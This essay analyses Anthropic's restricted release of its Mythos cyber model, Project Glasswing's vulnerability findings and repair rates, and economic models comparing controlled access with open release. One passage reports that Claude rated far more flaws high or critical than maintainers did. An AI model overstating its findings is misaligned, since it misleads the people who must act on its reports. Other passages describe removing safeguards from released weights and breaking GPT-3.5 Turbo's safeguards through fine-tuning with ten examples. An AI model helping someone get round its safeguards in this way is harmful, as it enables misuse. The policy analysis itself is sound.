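The company said it could not release the model to everyone because nobody had safeguards good enough to stop criminals from misusing it. It first responded with Claude Fable 5, which made the model widely available but blocked work that could help attackers as well as defenders. In August it began letting business customers use Mythos 5 to scan their own code. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that these customers received a list of flaws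 and suggested repairs but could not give the model other instructions. Because customers can repair their code without being able to direct the model to attack anyone, it is much easier for Anthropic to serve small organisations that it has no time to vet.

In October, Anthropic merged Project Glasswing with its programme for verifying security professionals, and Glasswing's members moved to a level called Specialized Access. By then Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1. It had suggested in April that an independent body might be best placed to run this work in the medium term, but in October it was still deciding who qualified.

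### Many flaws found, few fixed

Anthropic's first update on *Project Glasswing*, published on 22 May 2026, reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects and estimated that they contained 6,202 serious flaws. Human reviewers checked 1,752 of these and found that about 91% were real and 62% were real and serious.

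Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75. It was still early, since maintainers normally have 90 days and took two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw. But some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not cope with the reports.

The later figures conflict. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck has followed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws. On 2 November the ledger listed 37,966 findings, with details for 7,349 and 217 marked as fixed, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). At the end of November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported Anthropic's own figures: 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and 629 confirmed repairs.

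Comparing 217 repairs with nearly 38,000 findings makes the programme look worse than it was. Most of those findings had not reached anyone who could fix them, and the ledger seems to miss many repairs. Garrity noted in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that the ledger listed 202 repairs in September, while Anthropic claimed 421 on its own dashboard. The open-source figures also leave out partners' repairs to their own products, such as Mozilla's 271. Maintainers had fixed about one flaw in eight, according to Anthropic's November figures.

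That is still a low rate after seven months, and Garrity's analysis helps explain it. By September, fewer than a tenth of the findings had reached a maintainer, because people had to check them first. Claude had also exaggerated the danger. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers called only 51.3% that severe. Anthropic later launched a free service that sends AI-generated reports straight to maintainers who ask for them. This removes one delay but gives the maintainers more to check. Of the 34 published reports on curl, its developers rejected 19 because they didn't describe security flaws, and confirmed six, all minor.

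Companies repaired flaws much faster than open-source projects did. In three weeks, customers used Claude Opus 4.7, an ordinary commercial model, to fix more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to companies fixing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and a longer reporting process. Slow repairs, rather than lack of access to the best model, therefore often delayed protection for open-source software.

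### How the conduct compares with the theory

In the vaccine models, a monopolist leaves people unprotected by charging too much. Anthropic began by giving protection away, through credits that averaged about $2 million per participant. Most organisations still went without the model because Anthropic hadn't selected them, rather than because of the price. A planner worried about criminals might restrict access in this way, but so might a company that wanted large customers to try its product free before they had to pay.

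The choice of partners fits both explanations too. Repairing software that 100 million people use protects people who never pay Anthropic, which is what a planner would want. But firms such as Microsoft and JPMorganChase are among the most valuable customers an AI company could have. The free scans and donations for open-source projects are harder to explain as an attempt to sell to those projects, because they have little money, but this help could still improve Anthropic's reputation.

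Anthropic's spending was less well suited to the shortage of people to make repairs. At the launch, it offered $25 in credits for every dollar it gave in cash, and its $35 million fund for open-source security in August was also in credits. Credits can pay for AI to draft repairs, but not for the time volunteers spend deciding whether a repair is safe. They also cost Anthropic less than their face value if its prices exceed the cost of the computing. A public body with the same budget might have spent more of it on maintainers.

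There is little sign that any seller of warnings has leaked flaws to attackers, which is the most harmful conduct in the theory. By November, VulnCheck had traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of them. This doesn't rule out leaks, because many of the flaws may have been of little use to attackers.

Anthropic also became less willing to keep flaws secret as competitors improved. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), published on 16 November, cuts the time before the company publishes a serious flaw from 90 days to 30, starting in January 2027. Anthropic's reason is that other models can increasingly find the same flaws. This is roughly what the theory of selective disclosure predicts, since a secret loses its value once others can discover it. The shorter deadline also puts more pressure on maintainers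 who were already asking for fewer reports. Anthropic promises to suggest a repair where possible, to agree on a pace before sending many reports to one project, and to allow longer for software that is hard to update.

Defenders of the restriction can argue that a general release in April would have given everyone, including criminals, a tool that could build attacks on unrepaired flaws. The programmer Simon Willison supported the restriction at the time in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). The slow repairs since then strengthen this argument, because a general release would have exposed many flaws at once, but they also weaken it, because a head start protects people only if someone uses it to make repairs.

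### Why the case doesn't settle the argument

Anthropic behaved better than the profit-seeking monopolist in most of the economic models, but its monopoly was not secure. A competitor matched it within weeks, and Anthropic expected many more to follow within a year, so it had little future income to lose by helping to remove the threat. It also had many other products to sell to the same customers and was discussing the AI model with the US government.

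The timing of Anthropic's access rules doesn't show whether it restricted access for profit or out of caution, either. Anthropic gave more people access as competitors caught up, and the August expansion came within days of GLM-5.3's launch. A company seeking profit would loosen its rules under competition, but so would a cautious one, because withholding a capability protects fewer people once criminals can get it elsewhere. Anthropic says it was waiting for better safeguards, which did arrive during the same months.

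To tell these explanations apart, someone would need to see what a company did when its safeguards were ready and no competitor was close. If it still kept prices high or excluded harmless customers, caution would be a poor explanation. In 2026 competitors arrived before the safeguards were ready, so nobody could run this test. Outsiders also relied on Anthropic for most of the figures, and Anthropic's ledger received only two bulk updates in its first few months. A company with a longer lead could publish even less, and nobody else would have a model good enough to find what it had left out.

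## Whether open release makes society safer

Open release would end a monopoly even if no competitor had caught up, because the company holding it could no longer charge for access, choose its customers or cut them off. In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, Brooks warns that keeping the best models proprietary could leave people "unable to meaningfully inspect, adapt, or control" the digital services they use.

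Open release also lets criminals modify a model. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), people who have a model's weights can remove its safeguards more easily, and a developer that publishes an improved version can't be sure that others will adopt it. A company can withdraw a hosted model that proves dangerous, but not one that people have already downloaded.

Hosted models can also be tampered with if companies let customers train them further. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's own training service to break the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. But OpenAI could at least close that service or screen the examples.

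### Free protection and more attacks

In the earlier example of an AI service that protects computers, the monopolist covered 45% of users. Damage from attacks and the cost of protection totaled $34.75 per user.

Now suppose the monopolist publishes its model. Protection still costs $10 per user to run, and a fifth of users can't deploy it at any price. The rest all do, because going without would cost them at least $20. But attackers also have the model, which multiplies the number of attacks by m. Each unprotected user then expects to lose 100 × 0.2 × m, or 20m dollars. Since one user in five is unprotected, the average loss is 4m, and protecting the others costs an average of $8. The total is

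4m + 8

This stays below $34.75 until m reaches about 6.7, so release would leave society better off if it made attacks five times as frequent, but not seven times.

The result depends heavily on how many users can't deploy the model:

| Users who can't deploy it | Total loss after release | Release beats monopoly if m is below |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | m + 9 | 25.8 |
| 20% | 4m + 8 | 6.7 |
| 30% | 9m + 7 | 3.1 |
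| 40% | 16m + 6 | 1.8 |
| 55% | 30.25m + 4.5 | 1 |

In the last row, open release protects the same number of people as the monopolist did, so it has no benefit to offset the extra attacks.

The example also assumes that attackers can't get a similar model elsewhere. If they could, and attacks tripled no matter what the company did, a company with a monopoly would raise its price and still cover only 48% of users. The total loss would be about $85 per user under monopoly and $20 after release.

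A government could buy protection from the monopolist for the same four fifths of users. If attackers still lacked the model, the total loss would be $12. Open release would lead to a larger loss if it increased attacks at all. The case for release is therefore much stronger when the monopolist sells to users one at a time than when it has a public contract.

### Whom restriction delays

How much open release helps attackers depends on what they could get without it. Commey divides the people affected into three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal a model, train a copy on its answers, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign model. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is easy to get. Defenders are spread across many organisations, and those with little funding often lack the options that sophisticated attackers have.

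Commey compares four policies: controlled access, a defender-first window followed by public release, and immediate release with either default safeguards or hardly any.

Under controlled access, each group has to wait for an adequate substitute. In Commey's baseline, sophisticated attackers wait about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43 years. The chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is

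e^(−λt)

where λ is 1 divided by the average wait in years. After one year, 39% of sophisticated attackers and 50% of defenders would still be without one. Publishing the model at the start would have given it to all of them, so release adds more to the defenders' abilities than to these attackers'. Restriction delays both groups, but it delays defenders more.

Open release helps attackers more than defenders if defenders would find substitutes faster. In another of Commey's examples, attackers would wait five years on average for a substitute and defenders eight months. After a year, release adds nearly four times as much to attackers' abilities as to defenders'. Even when attackers would find substitutes faster, they can gain more from release if the model is much more useful for attack than for defence.

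The best argument for restricting a model is that it would hinder opportunistic attackers, few of whom would find a substitute. Releasing the model gives these attackers almost its full benefit. Foreign spies are more likely to have alternatives, so a government worried about spies might accept release while one worried about petty criminals opposed it, even if both agreed about what the model could do.

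### The point at which release wins

Controlled access prevents harm by sophisticated attackers only until they find a substitute. Commey gives later harm less weight, at a rate of 35% a year, so the share of their harm that would happen anyway is λ/(λ + 0.35). In a simplified version of his model, where harm rises in proportion to attackers' abilities, release is better when

λ / (λ + 0.35) > θ

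Here θ is the advantage control would have over release if these attackers could never find a substitute, divided by the harm they would do if they had the model from the start.

Suppose they would do $100 million of harm with the model, and control would be $75 million better than release if they could never find another model. Then θ is 0.75, and release is better if they would take less than about eleven months, on average, to find another. If the advantage of control were $50 million, release would be better for any average wait shorter than about three years.

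There may be no such threshold. If opportunistic criminals would do so much damage that control's advantage came to $120 million, control would be better even if every sophisticated attacker already had a substitute, while large enough other benefits would make release better even if sophisticated attackers never found a substitute.

### Giving defenders a head start

A defender-first window keeps the model from attackers for a while without denying it to defenders. It gives defenders a real head start only if they put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the company publishes the model. Commey's formula for the chance of this is

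P = [μ / (μ + λ)] × [1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)]

where μ is 1 divided by the average time defenders need, λ is the same for the attackers' wait, and τ is the length of the window, all in years.

In Commey's baseline, defenders need nearly five months on average, and a one-year window succeeds about 70% of the time. If defenders need two years and attackers three months, it succeeds only 11% of the time. Making the window permanent would hardly help, because attackers would still beat defenders in eight cases out of nine. Commey therefore recommends tying public release to results, such as tested repairs and protected systems. Project Glasswing's slow repairs to open-source software show why a date alone is a poor guide to when to release.

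Landolt and colleagues look more closely at why defenders are slow. An attacker has to find a flaw and build a working attack. A defender has to find the flaw, write a repair, test it and send it out, and users then take about nine weeks to install it. A panel of five simulated security experts, all run on GPT-5.1, estimated each model's chance of completing a step in a given week. Their estimates imply these average times, leaving aside attackers who work backwards from a repair:

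| Who has which model | Weeks until a working attack | Weeks until a repair goes out |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides have Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Both sides have Mythos Preview | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| Only defenders have Mythos Preview | 11.7 | 10.2 |

Giving the better model to both attackers and defenders speeds up both, but it widens the attackers' lead from about 1.5 weeks to 3.1 because the model helps most with building attacks and defenders have more steps to complete. Giving the model only to defenders puts them ahead.

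In the full model, upgrading both attackers and defenders from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raises the frequency of attacks by about a quarter but barely changes defenders' losses. Giving defenders Mythos Preview 24 weeks early cuts the frequency of attacks by about a fifth compared with releasing it to everyone at once. When Landolt and colleagues varied the panel's estimates, some head start was best in 80% to 95% of the runs.

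The 24 weeks shouldn't be taken as advice, because the best length depends on how much harm delay is assumed to cause, and it falls to 12 weeks if there is one flaw to repair instead of two. In the model, attackers also use the older AI until the window closes, but a competitor's release can end the advantage sooner.

Landolt and colleagues find that the speed of writing and testing repairs affects defenders' losses more than the speed of finding flaws does. This is another reason to pay people to test repairs.

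### How the four policies rank

Commey also calculates an overall score for each policy, counting harm, everyday benefits and irreversible losses. He then repeats the calculation with 2,048 combinations of values for thirteen inputs, and again with wider ranges.

| Policy | Baseline score | Best policy, main ranges | Best policy, wider ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window | −1.067 | 31.3% | 23.7% |
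| Open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

Commey chose illustrative inputs rather than estimating them from data. The percentages are shares of the combinations he tried, so 43.6% isn't the probability that open weights with safeguards are the right choice. Controlled access comes out best in 7.7% of cases with narrower input ranges and 32.3% with wider ones, so the results depend heavily on the ranges chosen. The baseline window lasts 1.72 years, but that is close to the two-year limit Commey imposed, and he warns against reading it as a recommendation.

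Safeguards improve open release's score even though sophisticated attackers can remove them. In the baseline, the safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse but make the model 13% less useful to defenders.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* finds that how often controlled access comes out ahead depends much more on the level of opportunistic misuse than on how quickly sophisticated attackers find substitutes. Controlled access comes out ahead in 2.5% of cases where opportunistic misuse is lowest and 38.2% where it is highest. It comes out ahead in 25.3% of cases in the quarter of the range where sophisticated attackers are slowest to find substitutes and 12.9% where they are fastest.

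Everyday benefits, such as privacy, competition, local control and services that keep running when a supplier fails, matter as much. Commey's baseline assumes that these benefits are more than four times as large under open weights with safeguards as under controlled access. This assumption adds about 0.74 to the score for open weights with safeguards, which is more than twice that policy's lead over controlled access. If none of the other three policies had such an advantage over controlled access, controlled access would rank first. The baseline therefore supports open release more for these wider benefits than for preventing attacks.

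### Why the leader keeps its model closed

These are a planner's rankings, and a company may favor open release more or less than a planner would. Controlled access brings in subscriptions and data about how customers use the model, whether or not it makes anyone safer. Open release can undercut a competitor or make the company's technology the standard.

Weak liability distorts both the decision to keep a model closed and the decision to publish it, as Commey points out. For example, a company that bears 5% of the harm it causes would count $80 million of additional harm to defenders as only $4 million, so it would keep a model closed if doing so earned it an extra $50 million. If publishing would bring in $30 million but let criminals do $200 million of damage, the company would count that damage as $10 million and publish.

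A company that is ahead has less reason to publish than one that is behind. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) models competition between developers who each want to be as far ahead of their best rival as possible, or as little behind. Publishing an AI model brings the developer help from outsiders, such as corrections and new recruits, but rivals learn from it too.

Suppose three developers score 100, 90 and 60. If the third publishes its model, it gains 5 points and the others gain 2 each, because they can't learn much from a weaker model. The third developer then trails the leader by 37 points instead of 40. If the leader publishes, it gains 5 points but the second developer gains 8, which cuts the leader's lead from 10 points to 7. The third developer therefore publishes and the leader doesn't.

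*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) also finds that a developer generally moves towards closed release as its model improves. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) finds that a larger lead over open alternatives favours staying closed, and that the leader may even gain by making the open-source community less efficient. A monopoly holder is therefore the company least likely to end its monopoly voluntarily, and a government that wanted its model released would probably have to pay or compel the company to release it.

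Mladenovic and colleagues measure social welfare by total scientific progress. By that measure, publishing is good if it helps developers improve their models, even if criminals use those models too. Their paper explains who publishes, but a government can't use it to judge whether publishing makes people safer. Landolt and colleagues measure harm from attacks, but leave out most of the other benefits of an open model.

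Publication might also slow the race between developers. *How do open AI models affect incentive to race?* assumes that a closed company can charge only for how much better its model is than the best free one. Suppose customers pay $1 million a day for each point of quality above the free model. The company's model scores 60 and the free one 50, and the company could upgrade to 80. Over 100 days, the upgrade would raise its revenue from $1 billion to $3 billion. If the free model scored 70, the upgrade would raise revenue from zero to $1 billion, half the gain.

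The incentive falls only if the free model overtakes the company's current model. If the free model improved from 50 to 55, the upgrade would still be worth $2 billion. The calculation also covers only sales, and a company that hoped to control the first superhuman AI might not slow down even if customers had a better free chatbot.

### Can access prevent superhuman AI?

*Political economy of superhuman AI* (Ismail, 2022) makes the more ambitious argument that access could prevent superhuman AI from existing at all. It presents this as a theorem about games in which two players take turns and can see every move. To count as superhuman, an AI must beat a representative person at some game, never lose to that person at any game, and never play worse than the human average.

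Ismail proves that no AI can be superhuman under three assumptions: the person can read the AI's program and therefore knows its strategy, the person always chooses the best reply, and the AI can't copy the person's mind to predict that reply.

The proof uses the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing to stop or continue. In a version with ten turns, whoever stops on turn t gets t + 1 dollars, and the other player gets t − 1. If nobody stops, the player who moved last gets $10 and the other gets $12. The player with the last turn does better by stopping and taking $11. The other player can foresee this and does better by stopping on turn 9. The same reasoning applies to every earlier turn, so the first player stops immediately and gets $2, and the other gets nothing.

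In experiments with games like this, people usually continue for several turns and earn much more. An AI that stopped immediately would do worse than the average person, so a superhuman AI must be willing to continue. But if it plans to stop on turn 7, a person who has read its program can stop on turn 6. The person gets $7 and the AI gets $5, so the AI has lost and isn't superhuman.

The theorem depends on a very demanding definition of superhuman AI. An AI could lose this game and still be better than anyone at breaking into networks or designing weapons. Knowing an opponent's strategy also doesn't always help, since reading the program of a perfect chess player wouldn't enable anyone to beat it.

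Publishing a model's weights also gives people less than Ismail assumes. The weights are billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from them what the model will do in a new situation. People could run a copy to find out, but the owner might give the original more computing power or information that the copy lacks. An AI trained on vast records of human behaviour might also predict people well enough to undermine the third assumption, and Ismail accepts that the result can fail if any of the three is false. Still, a company would find it harder to deceive inspectors who could run the same model themselves, which is a more modest argument for open release.

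### Whether defenders use what they are given

A published model protects only the organisations that can use it. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, doubt that most organisations are ready to use one. They describe "trailing-edge organizations" that rely on old software, have few security staff and are slow to install fixes. In a British government survey they cite, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. The survey also found that 40% had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides a password, and 19% had given staff any cybersecurity training in the past year.

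These precautions don't require advanced AI, so businesses that haven't taken them seem unlikely to get much from a free model that finds flaws. But the survey doesn't measure how many businesses can't deploy AI protection. Some businesses could benefit without running the model themselves, if their software suppliers used it to find and fix flaws.

Murphy and Stone argue that many organisations have got away with weak security because criminals had too few skilled people to attack them all. Suppose an attack on a small business costs $5,000 in skilled work and brings in $2,000 on average. A criminal seeking money has no reason to attempt it. If AI cuts the cost to $100, the attack becomes profitable. Open release could therefore increase attacks most on the organisations least able to use the model for defence. Murphy and Stone expect many of these organisations to spend more on security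 only after an attack does serious damage.

Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, gives a formula for the chance of a break-in when both sides can use AI. In simplified notation, it is

q = q₀h / [q₀h + (1 − q₀)(1 + D)]

where q₀ is the chance of a break-in without AI, h is the number of times stronger AI makes the attack, and D is the strength AI adds to the defence. Suppose q₀ is 20% and AI triples the strength of attacks. If D is 2, defence is also three times as strong, and the chance stays at 20%. For an organisation that doesn't use AI, D is zero and the chance rises to 43%.

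Attackers can also use AI to get around each target's particular defences. If this halves D, even an organisation that uses AI faces a 27% chance of a break-in. Bono adds that defenders can't solve this just by using AI to attack their own systems first, because they also have to fix each flaw they find without interrupting or breaking those systems, while an attacker only has to find a way in.

Bono shows that defenders with many systems do better when signs of an attack on one system help them detect attacks on the others. He argues, without a formal proof, that organisations will share too few of these warnings because much of the benefit goes to others. They may also spend too much on defences that only send attackers elsewhere. A free model makes defence cheaper, but it doesn't give organisations a reason to share what they learn.

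### Who owns the computers

Organisations with good security staff still need computers that can run the model. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 and recommended running it on at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that AI systems use. Few small hospitals could do that. OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss model needs only 16 gigabytes of memory, but a model that small may not be an adequate substitute for the best one.

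According to figures that Gomes cites, public cloud companies have data centres in only 39 countries, and they offer the chips that AI needs in only 30 of those. The United States has about three quarters of the computing power in the world's AI clusters, and China has about 15%. An organisation elsewhere may therefore be free to download a model but still have to rent foreign computers to run it. But it can move the model to another data centre if its provider raises prices or cuts it off, which a customer of a hosted model usually can't do.

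Running models is also getting cheaper. The cost of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Gomes points out that training hasn't become cheap in the same way, so people who rely on downloaded models still depend on whoever trains the next one. If that developer stops releasing its models, these users keep the old one but fall behind.

Gomes also argues that restriction can drive people to tools that nobody supervises. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisations had banned. This shows that bans on use are hard to enforce, but not that publishing a dangerous model would be safer. Gomes proposes releasing model weights openly and using chips that can verify what people run on them. These checks would be hard to apply to older chips and could threaten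 civil liberties.

A monopoly holder could also publish an old model and keep its best one private. A forum post criticising AI 2027, a scenario of how AI might develop over the next few years, argues that even models a year behind the leaders could be very dangerous, for example by helping someone create a virus. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, replied that a year's lag could make open models irrelevant if AI were improving extremely fast. The leaders' far better AI would probably find and stop anyone who tried to create such a virus. If so, publishing old models would be less dangerous than it looks, but people would still depend for their safety on whoever owned the better AI.
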